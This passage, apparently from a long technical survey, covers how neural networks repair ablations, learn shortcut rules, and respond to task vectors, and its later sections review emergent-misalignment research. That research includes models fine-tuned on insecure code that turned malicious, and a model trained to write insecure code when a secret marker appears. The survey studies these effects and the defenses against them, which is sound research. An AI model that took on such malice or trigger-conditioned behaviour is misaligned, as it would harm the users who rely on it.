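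The repair came from two kinds of change. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more than before, as layer 20 did after layer 18 was removed. Some later blocks of neurons, which normally lower the logit of the favored answer, also lowered it less once the ablation had weakened that answer. The attention layers accounted for more of the repair after early ablations. After attention layer 23 of 32 was removed, almost all of the repair came from the neurons.

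In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested models from the GPT-2 (2019), Pythia (2023) and Llama (2023) families on ordinary text rather than selected facts, and found self-repair after removing single attention heads. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed partial repair, but the amount varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head.

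### Repair without a backup

Part of this repair requires no change in any other component. Before computing the logits, a language model divides the running total by a scaling factor that is proportional to the total's size. A useful head usually pushes the total in the same direction as other components do, so removing it makes the total smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda showed that, if nothing else responds,

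change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × L + (S/S′) × D,

where L is the original logit, D is the change in the head's direct effect, and S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation.

Suppose the logit L is 10, the head's direct effect drops from 0.5 to 0, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so scaling has repaired 0.19 of the expected loss of 0.5. But scaling also amplifies the logits of wrong answers, so it doesn't restore the particular rule the head contributed to. Because of scaling, removing one rule's contribution also slightly strengthens any other rule in the model, even if the two share no parts.

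Rushing and Nanda estimated that scaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, counting only the words on which the head matters most. The figure is rough because they capped each word's value between 0 and 100% to keep extreme cases from dominating the average. They also say that scaling explains up to around 30% of the self-repair itself, which is a different quantity.

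The rest of the self-repair comes from later heads and neurons, but there is no reliable single figure for how much each contributes. A few neurons often provide much of the repair. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that restored the most, out of 11,008 in the final layer, restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, and their changes partly canceled out.

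Most of the helpful neurons in the smaller models had been lowering the correct answer's logit before the ablation. Suppose a head adds 1 to that logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. If we remove the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3 instead of 1. The model appears to have repaired 70% of the damage, even though it has no second mechanism for finding the answer.

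Self-repair is therefore weak evidence of redundancy, and it counts against strictly parallel modules. If two modules are strictly parallel, removing one doesn't change the other, so the margin falls by exactly the amount the removed module added. A component that contributes more when another is removed must depend on the other's output, directly or indirectly, so the relationship is serial even if the component could do the whole task alone.

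### Why models repair themselves

It's puzzling that a model can withstand damage that it never encounters in use. One early explanation, that dropout during training favors models with spare components, can't be the whole explanation because McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda tentatively favor the idea that each layer refines a draft of the answer held in the running total. On this view, a later head that can do the same job as an earlier one does it only when the earlier head hasn't, so it takes over if the earlier head is missing. GPT-2 Small contains heads that copy a name to the end of a sentence, along with "backup" heads that do so when the main ones are disabled. The backup heads do more than fill in, since they also copy names in other kinds of text. They also start copying in the original task if researchers give them the input that the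 main heads received.

This explanation doesn't cover every head. Rushing and Nanda noted that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous word, don't seem to have backups. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a speculative forum post, proposes a simpler explanation, that a model has backup heads because it learned several similar rules at the same time.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that later layers also correct earlier ones when nothing is damaged. The paper compares what different layers add to the running total using cosine similarity, which is 1 for contributions in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven families of openly available models, the average between neighboring layers was about −0.2. If two such contributions are equally large, the second cancels about a fifth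 of the first. Layers further apart didn't oppose each other on average.

The five families were Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, mostly in versions from 2024. The effect was absent in GPT-2 and in Microsoft's Phi models. It was also absent in OLMo 7B after 5% of training but visible after 21%, so it develops during training. Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of a layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and found that the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. They suggest that a layer adds possible features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones.

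If so, some self-repair is almost inevitable, because when a layer's contribution is removed, the next layer no longer cancels part of it. A component's direct effect can also overstate its lasting influence. Chughtai and colleagues' percentages leave out several components that lowered the correct answer, which may have been responding to the mechanisms that raised it. Patrawala and colleagues didn't test the Pythia models, so we don't know how far this applies to those models.

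### What repair does to a double dissociation

Self-repair can hide a real double dissociation or create a false one. Suppose that rules A and B each start with a margin of 4 and need at least 2.5 to work reliably, and that repair, where it occurs, restores 70% of the loss.

| Design | Part removed | Margin under A | Margin under B | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts, both rules repaired | A's part | 2.8 | 4 | Neither rule needs this part |
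| | B's part | 4 | 2.8 | Neither rule needs this part |
| Shared parts X and Y, uneven repair | X | 2 | 3.4 | Only A needs X |
| | Y | 3.4 | 2 | Only B needs Y |

In the first design, each rule depends on its own part for its whole margin, but the test shows no dissociation because repair keeps both rules working. In the second, X and Y each add 2 to the margin under both rules, so ablating either one initially lowers both margins to 2. If the model repairs only B after losing X and only A after losing Y, the result looks like a perfect double dissociation, even though the two rules share all their parts. Such uneven repair is plausible, given how much Rushing and Nanda found repair to vary.

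Recording margins solves only part of the problem. In the first design, the margins show that each part serves only one rule. In the second design, removing X lowers B's margin by only 0.6, which greatly understates how much B normally relies on X.

Stronger interventions can overcome repair, but they do more than remove a feature. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value. A large effect then shows that the feature can influence the answer, but not that the model would fail without it.

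It is more informative to run each ablation twice, once with all later components and the scaling factor frozen at their original values, and once with everything free to change. In the second design, the frozen run would show both margins falling to 2, which reveals the shared parts. The frozen run alone isn't enough, because it also hides serial dependence. For example, Bhaskar and colleagues' three early heads in BERT would look much less important if later heads couldn't change when those three were removed.

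If the logit falls less in the free run than in the frozen one, later components have compensated for the missing output, whereas a larger fall means they relied on it. These two effects can cancel, so equal falls don't prove that later components didn't respond. Changing the input to one later component at a time, as in a path test, would help to separate the effects.

Removing a rule from a running model is still hard, because one would have to disable both the original mechanism and whatever takes over for it, which may differ from prompt to prompt. When Rushing and Nanda removed one head from Pythia-160M (2023) and looked at the words where repair was greatest, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of them. The backups found on one group of prompts could therefore be the wrong ones for another.

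## Changing one rule in image classifiers, and adding task vectors

To ablate a rule, researchers first have to find the parts of the network that compute it. They can skip this step by training the network further on data chosen to favor one rule, or by moving all its weights in a chosen direction. They then measure how each rule changes. Much of this work uses image classifiers that can rely on either a true cue, such as a bird, or a *shortcut*, such as the water behind it.

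### When the network has only one rule

If a network has learned only the shortcut, there is no second rule to strengthen. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets on which this happens. Each cue was a single number, and any one of them was enough to determine the label. For the easy cue, one class had negative values and the other had positive values, so one threshold separated them. For a harder cue, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four thresholds.

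To see which cues a network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a cue's values among the examples, so that it no longer indicated the label. The network did no better than guessing when they shuffled the easy cue, but shuffling all the harder cues did not change its answers, even when there were 249 of them. They call this preference for the easy cue *simplicity bias*.

They found the same thing with images that showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard types of classifier used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photos alone. Shuffling the photos left the logits essentially unchanged, so the digit rule wasn't just outweighing a weaker photo rule.

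Networks can ignore a harder cue even when it is more reliable. In another dataset, the easy cue could give at most 95% accuracy, while each harder cue, now with seven bands, could give 100%. The networks still ignored the harder cues and got about 95% of new examples right. They got over 98% of training examples right, presumably by memorizing many of the exceptions to the easy cue.

Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer learns only the easy cue on a simplified dataset. The proof uses a loss that falls to exactly zero once the margin is large enough, so the network has no pressure to learn a second rule. The usual classifier loss never quite reaches zero. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) noted that the earlier evidence came from partly artificial datasets and gave a more general definition of simplicity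 bias for such networks.

These results fit Vaintrob and Panickssery's condition that networks learn redundant rules when the rules are about equally easy. But a network could also contain detectors for the harder cue without using them in its final layer, and shuffling inputs wouldn't reveal them.

### Retraining the final layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, looked for such detectors. Their main dataset, Waterbirds, places photos of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. In the standard training set, the background matches the bird in about 95% of images. They measured accuracy for each combination of bird and background and reported the lowest, called worst-group accuracy. They also tested the networks on birds against a plain gray background.

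| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, gray background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The networks recognized birds about equally well in all three cases, but a conflicting background could influence the prediction more than the bird did. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore froze the earlier layers and trained a new final layer on a small set with equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because most backgrounds in that average help identify the bird. Retraining every layer from scratch on the small set gave a worst-group accuracy of only 35.6%.

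The new final layer changes how much each cue counts, much like adjusting α and β in the earlier example with a shared internal state. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the logits for a bird on a background approximately equaled the sum of the logits for each alone. A linear final layer doesn't guarantee this, because earlier layers could have mixed the cues. The two rules therefore nearly meet the criterion that outputs add, although they may still share early detectors.

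It is less clear that the network learned both rules from Waterbirds, because it had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos. Adding a new final layer to that network and training only that layer on Waterbirds gave 88.7% worst-group accuracy. When the network instead started from random weights, retraining its final layer gave only 53.9%. But Waterbirds has only about 4,800 training images, which may be too few for a network to learn to recognize birds. On a larger set of celebrity photos, where the task was to recognize blond hair and the shortcut was gender, retraining the final layer raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0% without any pretraining.

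Kirichenko and colleagues also repeated Shah and colleagues' design, with a 0 or 1 above a harder image. When the two halves always agreed in training, the network relied entirely on the upper digit and scored 0% on the worst group. When the lower half was a 7 or a 9, a new final layer could still recover the lower digit with about 99% accuracy. A new final layer on a network trained only on the upper digits reached about 92%, so the first network had learned something about the lower digits that wasn't reflected in its answers.

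When the lower half showed cars and trucks, the new final layer did no better than one added to a network trained only on 0s and 1s, which reached 61.4%. This fits Shah and colleagues' finding that networks ignore the photos. But when the halves disagreed in just 1% of the training images, so the digit rule was sometimes wrong, the network learned to recognize the vehicles well. Whether a network has two rules to tune therefore depends on how much harder the second cue is to learn and whether the cues ever conflict in the training data.

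Even when a network has both rules, its final layer may have limited control over them. Standard ImageNet classifiers tend to use texture more than shape. On images where the two conflict, one such network followed shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining only its final layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while a whole network trained on those images followed shape 81.4% of the time. Retraining the final layer also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos from 76.0% to 65.1%.

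### Paths between solutions

Another way to study competing rules is to train one network to use each and examine the networks that lie between them in weight space. The straight path from weights θ₁ to weights θ₂ is

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂,

with t running from 0 to 1. The path has a *barrier* if the loss along it rises above the corresponding weighted average of the losses at its ends. Two solutions are *mode connected* if some path between them, straight or curved, has no barrier.

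A small example shows why the shape of the path matters. Let a network's margin be u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂, where the cues x₁ and x₂ are both 1 in training. One solution sets u₁ and v₁ to 2 and the other weights to zero, so it uses only the first cue. Another does the same with the second cue. Each has a margin of 4 and a loss of 0.018. Halfway along the straight path between them, all four weights are 1, the margin is 2 and the loss is 0.127. A curved path can pass through the point where all four weights are √2, keeping the margin at 4 throughout.

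The same barrier would appear if x₁ and x₂ were the same cue detected by different neurons. Researchers therefore often reorder one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible before comparing the networks.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) added a small box to photos of ten kinds of object. The box's position indicated the class. They trained some networks on photos with boxes and others on photos without. Curved paths of low loss connected the two kinds of network, but loss rose along the straight paths between them, even after the neurons were reordered. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks without a straight low-loss path between them must use different mechanisms.

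They define "mechanisms" by behavior, so two networks have similar mechanisms if the same changes to the input, such as moving the box, leave their losses unaffected. A barrier is therefore evidence that the networks use different rules, but not that those rules have separate parts. The absence of a barrier doesn't prove that the rules are the same, because in a linear model with squared error, a straight path of zero loss connects any two perfect solutions, whichever cues they use.

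Barriers also separate language models that follow different rules. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared copies of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of their training examples and the starting weights of their final layer. Loss stayed low along straight paths between copies that relied on shared words, and between copies that handled changes in word order better, but paths from one group to the other had barriers.

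In a related experiment on recognizing paraphrases, models near the boundary between the groups sometimes drifted toward the better rule, but those well inside either group moved further from the other group as training continued. So more training on the same data may not replace a crude rule. The barriers don't imply that the rules use separate circuits, though, because BERT's better rule appears to use some of the same attention heads as the crude one.

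### Why fine-tuning can leave a shortcut in place

Barriers also help explain why a network may keep a shortcut after fine-tuning on data without it. Lubana and colleagues took networks trained on photos, 60% of which had boxes, and fine-tuned them on 2,500 photos without boxes. They then tested the networks on several kinds of images, including some that kept the original box but had a random photo behind it.

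| Method | Accuracy without a box | With the correct box | With a random box | With the correct box and a random photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Retraining the final layer | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network still followed the box on most images that had one. Retraining the final layer didn't remove the shortcut either, although it had worked on Waterbirds. Both methods probably failed because the fine-tuning photos contained no boxes. If the margin is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₂ represents the box, the gradient for w₂ is proportional to x₂. Since x₂ is zero in every fine-tuning photo, w₂ doesn't change. In Kirichenko and colleagues' balanced data, the backgrounds were still present but misleading half the time, so training reduced their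 weight.

Networks fine-tuned with small or medium steps generally stayed connected to the original by a straight low-loss path and kept the shortcut. Large steps could remove it, but Lubana and colleagues expected them to damage useful features as well. Their alternative, *connectivity-based fine-tuning*, minimizes the sum of three terms:

- the usual loss on photos without boxes
- a term that pushes the loss toward 1 at random points on the straight path back to the original network, measured on photos with boxes
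- a term that makes the network's average internal state for each class similar with and without boxes.

The second term creates a barrier between the old network and the new one, and the third favors a solution that ignores the box. With this method, the box had almost no influence on the answers, and accuracy on plain photos was only 1.6 percentage points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. This is good evidence that one can weaken the shortcut without much harm to the photo rule. The reverse is less clear, since Lubana and colleagues didn't try to weaken the photo rule while preserving the shortcut.

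The method was less successful on a harder dataset with 100 classes. When 90% of the training photos had cues, the network still gave the class the cue indicated on 46.0% of random photos. The method also requires examples with and without the shortcut, so the researcher has to know what the shortcut is.

### Adding and subtracting task vectors

*Task arithmetic*, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced, changes a behavior without further training on the combined tasks. Fine-tuning a model with weights θ₀ on task t produces new weights θₜ, and the difference

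τₜ = θₜ − θ₀

is the *task vector*. Adding it to the original weights installs the behavior, and subtracting it weakens the behavior. One can also add several task vectors together, each multiplied by a strength α.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this on CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that matches images with text. They used eight tasks, such as recognizing cars, traffic signs and handwritten digits. In the largest version of CLIP, adding all eight task vectors raised average accuracy from 64.4% to 85.1%, about 89% of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models. Subtracting one task's vector lowered accuracy on that task from 64.4% to 18.0% on average, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.5% to 72.5%.

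This works if each vector changes the model only on its own task's inputs, a property that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call *weight disentanglement*. Let Dₜ be the set of inputs for task t, and suppose that no input belongs to two tasks. A model f is weight disentangled if

f(x; θ₀ + Σ αₜτₜ) = Σ gₜ(x; αₜτₜ) + g₀(x),

where gₜ is zero outside Dₜ, and g₀ is zero on the inputs of all the tasks. On a digit, only the digit task's term is nonzero, so changing the strength of any other vector has no effect.

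For example, suppose a model has two weights and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a positive output is correct for both of two tasks. Digits have the input (1, 1) and satellite photos have the input (1, −1). The original weights are (0.5, 0), so the output is 0.5 on both. Adding the digit vector, (1, 1), raises the output by 2 on digits and doesn't change it on satellite photos. Adding the satellite vector, (1, −1), raises the output by 2 on satellite photos and doesn't change it on digits. Adding both gives weights of (2.5, 0) and an output of 2.5 on both tasks. Subtracting the digit vector and adding the satellite vector gives weights of (0.5, −2), with outputs of −1.5 on digits and 2.5 on satellite photos. The tasks are perfectly disentangled, even though each vector changes both weights.

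Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure departures from this ideal with the *disentanglement error*. For two tasks, they compare the model containing both vectors with the model containing only the relevant one, and add the shares of answers that differ on each task. This measure can miss interference that doesn't change an answer. Suppose the satellite vector were (0, −2), which still adds 2 on satellite photos but now subtracts 2 on digits. With both vectors at full strength, the output on digits falls from 2.5 to 0.5, which is still correct, so the error is zero. At a satellite strength of 1.5, the output falls to −0.5, which changes the answer, so the error is above zero. In CLIP, the error was also small near the original weights and grew when the strengths exceeded 1.

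Pretraining seems to be necessary for disentanglement. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned randomly initialized networks, the smallest network averaged 48.5% accuracy on single tasks, but adding the eight task vectors together gave 5.5%, about the same as guessing.

They improved disentanglement by fine-tuning a linear approximation of the model,

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀),

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. In the smallest CLIP model, this raised the average accuracy with all eight vectors from 71.4% to 76.5%. The effects of task vectors always add in a linear approximation, but one task's vector can still disturb another task. To avoid this, the product τᵀ∇f has to be zero on the other task's inputs. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) points out that this is unlikely when the tasks share a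 feature, because both tasks then depend on the same weights. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) combines linear fine-tuning with an added penalty and reports errors close to zero when two vectors have equal strength.

Disentanglement is a useful definition of independent tuning for tasks with separate inputs, but it doesn't cover two rules for the same input, because an image that blends a digit with a pattern would belong to both tasks. Fine-tuning on such ambiguous images would also produce a single task vector for whatever mixture of rules the model learned. Getting a vector for each rule would require data that separate the rules, like the data Vaintrob and Panickssery used for their Hessian method. Disentangled tasks also need not have separate modules, as the two-weight example shows.

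### Interference depends on the prompt

For language models, the same prompt can involve several skills, so it makes more sense to ask whether the effects of task vectors add. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, tested this on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models (2024) with up to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models separately on tasks such as math, code and safety, then combined pairs of task vectors at various strengths. If two vectors don't interact, the logits should be

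logits with A alone + logits with B alone − original logits.

Zhu and colleagues measured how far the combined model's predictions were from this sum, then divided by how far the combined model had moved from the original. This ratio captures only the interaction between the vectors, not the nonlinear effects of each vector on its own.

In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the ratio on code prompts was 6.0 percentage points higher for the code and safety pair than for the code and math pair. On math prompts, the difference was only 0.1 points, so independence again depends on the inputs tested. Zhu and colleagues still found some regularity across tasks. For pairs involving new tasks, they correctly predicted the direction of all eight comparisons they had specified in advance.

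The difference between the two pairs also depended on the prompt format. On one set of public code prompts, it was 6.9 points. It fell to 0.3 when the researchers put the same prompts in the instruction format used for fine-tuning. In a chat format absent from fine-tuning, it was 12.5. Tests that ran the models' code to check whether it worked didn't reliably reveal the difference.

The drop to 0.3 may reflect growth in the ratio's denominator, the distance from the original model, rather than a change in how the vectors interact. Zhu and colleagues cite a companion study that explains it this way. For example, if the distance from the additive prediction stays at 0.02 while the distance from the original model grows from 0.1 to 0.4, the ratio drops from 20% to 5%.

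Comparing the vectors directly would be an easier way to check for interference. *Model Merging* (2026) proposes a measure that is zero when the main directions of change in each weight matrix are perpendicular across tasks and grows as the tasks share more directions. But a measure based only on weights gives the same value for every prompt, so it can't capture the differences that Zhu and colleagues found between code and math prompts.

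## Fine-tuning language models toward one narrow behavior

A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including behaviors nobody meant to teach. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on bad medical advice. Because every training question is about medicine, the data fit the narrow rule "give bad advice about medicine" and the broad rule "give bad advice" equally well. The broad rule includes the narrow one, whereas neither the digit rule nor the pattern rule includes the other. The question is whether a model can learn the narrow rule alone.

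### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task often changes its behavior well beyond that task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each followed by an answer with a security hole. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't mention the holes. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including some that recommended violence or called for the end of humanity, an effect which they named *emergent misalignment*. On eight selected questions, such as how to make money quickly, the fine-tuned model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

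They also ran two controls, which Giordani (2025) describes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The second control suggests that the model learned from what the answers implied about the assistant's intentions, since the code was insecure with or without the educational request.

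But the harmless purpose didn't fully prevent the model from learning the broader rule. Dubiński and colleagues later trained GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, on the educational data. It too gave malicious answers to unrelated questions when the prompt said the task was for educational purposes.

Training data other than bad code can also cause the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in GPT-4o, then replaced the code in the training data with wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while correct answers to the same questions didn't.

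One explanation is that fine-tuning damages a model's earlier safety training. Giordani argues for this view, proposing that narrow training interferes with a mechanism that supports safe behavior in general. But Wang and colleagues got similar results from a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so damage to safety training can't be the whole explanation.

### The narrow solution exists

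Turner, Soligo and colleagues asked in 2025 whether a model could learn to give bad medical advice without becoming malicious in general. A later version of the work appeared in 2026 as *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They obtained the narrow behavior by training the model to minimize

(loss on the bad medical advice) + λ × (KL divergence from the original model on other subjects).

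The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes changes in the model's predictions outside medicine. The resulting model gave bad medical advice but behaved normally on other subjects.

They then compared this narrow solution with the general one that ordinary training finds. They measured *efficiency* by the loss on the medical data for a given size of weight change, and *stability* by how much the loss rose when they added random noise to that change. The general solution was more efficient and more stable. It also consistently reached a lower loss on the narrow data, as Hao and Andrews note in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (2026).

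A small example shows why efficiency matters. Suppose fine-tuning has to raise the margin of bad medical answers by 4 and can change two weights, both starting at zero. The general weight g affects all subjects and adds 2g to the margin. The narrow weight n affects only medical questions and adds n.

Gradient descent changes g twice as fast as n, because g has twice the effect, and stops at g = 1.6 and n = 0.8. This gives the required 4 on medical questions but also adds 3.2 on every other subject. A strong penalty on other subjects keeps g at zero, so n has to reach 4, and the change in the weights is 4 units long instead of 1.8. If training continues without the penalty, g starts growing again.

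Something similar seems to happen in real models. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that Soligo and colleagues saw misalignment spread after only a little more training without the penalty. Changing the learning schedule may not be enough to reach the narrow solution either. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no strong runs that fit the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere.

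The narrow solution shows that a model can learn the narrow rule without the broad one, but not that the two have separate mechanisms. A model could have a single mechanism for harmful advice and learn to switch it on only for medical questions. It would then behave exactly like a model with a separate module for bad medical advice.

### Adding a trait during training

The penalty requires data from other subjects, but it doesn't require knowing how the model might misbehave there. Three other methods from 2025 instead target the unwanted trait.

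Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and hallucination (making things up). To compute the vector for malice, a researcher asks the model the same questions under two instructions, one telling it to be evil and one telling it to be helpful. The vector is the difference between the average internal states in the two cases,

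**e** = mean(**h** when evil) − mean(**h** when helpful),

where **h** is the state of one layer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the procedure can start from nothing more than a description of the trait in ordinary language.

Subtracting the vector while the model answers weakens the trait. *Preventative steering* instead adds α**e** to the layer's state during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The added vector already makes the model act maliciously, so the weights have to change less to produce that behavior during training.

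Fine-tuning a language model toward one narrow behavior can affect its other traits, as Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models from 2024, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on data that encouraged either hallucination or sycophancy. Without steering, each model showed the trait it had been trained on in 89% to 100% of tests.

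Steering against hallucination affected the models' refusals more than their hallucination. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest steering left hallucination at 77.3%, but on HarmBench, a standard test, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. In Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination stayed at 94.6%, while successful harmful requests fell from 61.0% to 22.0%. Accuracy on general knowledge questions changed by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of tests, so a check of the models' abilities would have missed these effects.

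Part of the improvement probably came from undoing damage done by fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B complied with harmful requests far more often after fine-tuning on the hallucination data than after fine-tuning on the sycophancy data, when it complied with 20% of them. The two traits may also overlap, since both hallucinating and complying with a harmful request involve answering when the model should decline.

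Some side effects were bad. Steering Llama-3.1-8B against sycophancy raised the share of HarmBench requests that succeeded from 8.2% to 11.9%, although compliance with unsafe requests fell slightly on another test. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the small changes are less reliable than the large ones for hallucination.

Preventative steering can also interfere with learning an unrelated skill. Kaczér and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful answers, to improve a small model at math. Ordinary training raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%. When they added the evil vector during training, accuracy stayed at 66% at a low strength and fell to 38% at a higher one. The steered model may have produced fewer good answers to reward.

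### Asking for the trait during training

*Inoculation prompting* does something similar with words. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, describe three steps:

1. Write an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You always speak in Spanish."
2. Put it before the training examples that show the trait, without changing the answers, and fine-tune the model as usual.
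3. Remove the instruction when using the model.

In their simplest test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math problems with every answer rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an inoculation prompt, the model applied both habits to other kinds of questions. When the inoculation prompt asked for Spanish during training, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the prompt asked for capitals, the model later answered in Spanish without them.

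In a second test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. Inoculating only the Spanish examples produced one that reliably answered in French, and inoculating only the French examples did the opposite.

These experiments come close to the kind of control that Vaintrob and Panickssery wanted, since the researcher can suppress either of two rules. But the researcher has to choose which one before training, and each choice usually produces a different model. The experiments don't show that one could turn Spanish up or down in a finished model without affecting capitals. Even during training, the separation was imperfect, since inoculating against Spanish made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well, though this didn't happen in Qwen2.5-7B.

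Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. Suppose the margin in favor of a Spanish answer is −2 without the instruction and 4 with it. The instruction then reduces the error signal from 0.881 to 0.018, as another rule that already favored Spanish would, so training changes the weights that favor Spanish very little.

Their further experiments support this explanation. Instructing the model that it writes code with subtle errors prevented emergent misalignment from insecure code, but a similar instruction that didn't mention errors did not. They also taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character named Bob speaks Spanish, and the instruction "You are Bob." then worked about as well as directly asking for Spanish. The result was weaker for a second character, Alice, who used capitals.

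The same explanation would account for the educational version of the insecure code. If the user has asked for a security hole, the model can make the answer likely without becoming malicious.

Prompts can still bring out the trait after inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models became malicious when given the inoculation prompt again, and sometimes when given a harmless prompt of a similar form or even one with the opposite meaning. The effect weakened but didn't disappear when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning. The models still seem to have learned the trait, but as something to show in a particular context.

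The user of this method must be able to describe the trait, and the wording matters. For models trained to write insecure code, instructions that mentioned malice worked better than ones that mentioned only evil. But the description can be fairly general. Tan and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a secret marker appeared in the request. An instruction that mentioned "an unusual token", without saying what it was, largely prevented the marker from causing broader misalignment.

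### Removing a concept during training

*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, introduced by Casademunt, Juang and colleagues in 2025, takes away the unwanted concept instead of supplying it. The researcher first looks for directions in the model's internal activity that seem to represent the concept, for example by reading texts that strongly activate each direction. If **v** is such a direction with length 1, every training step replaces the layer's state **h** with

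**h** − (**v** · **h**)**v**.

Ablating the direction **v** during fine-tuning sets the state's component along **v** to zero. Training can't lower the loss by using that direction, so it has to fit the data in another way. After training, the researcher runs the model without the ablation. Casademunt and colleagues reported that the method cut misaligned answers by a factor of ten in their emergent misalignment experiments, without harming performance on the training task.

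Preventative steering and concept ablation both aim to keep the trait out of the weights, but they do nearly opposite things during training. Steering adds the trait, so the weights don't have to change to produce it. Ablation removes a direction associated with the trait, so strengthening the trait along that direction has no effect on the answers and training doesn't reward it.

Ablation can affect other traits whose directions overlap with **v**. If a useful feature has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with **v**, ablation shortens it to 80% of its length throughout training. The fine-tuned model may then learn to rely on that feature less, or compensate in some other way. The method needs no examples of how the model should behave on other subjects, but someone has to guess well what might go wrong there and recognize the unwanted concept among the directions.

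### Keeping the narrow rule

If the narrow and broad rules can be tuned separately, a method should be able to remove the broad rule and leave the narrow one intact. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, on bad medical advice or insecure code and compared several defenses. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, which measures the broad rule, and to new questions from the training subject, which measures the narrow one.

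| Training | Medical data: unrelated questions | Medical data: medical questions | Code data: unrelated questions | Code data: code questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08% | 0.23% | 0.08% | 2.96% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.75% | 51.73% | 4.01% | 51.60% |
| KL penalty | 1.58% | 35.77% | 0.38% | 25.69% |
| Preventative steering | 0.17% | 29.67% | 0.08% | 51.28% |
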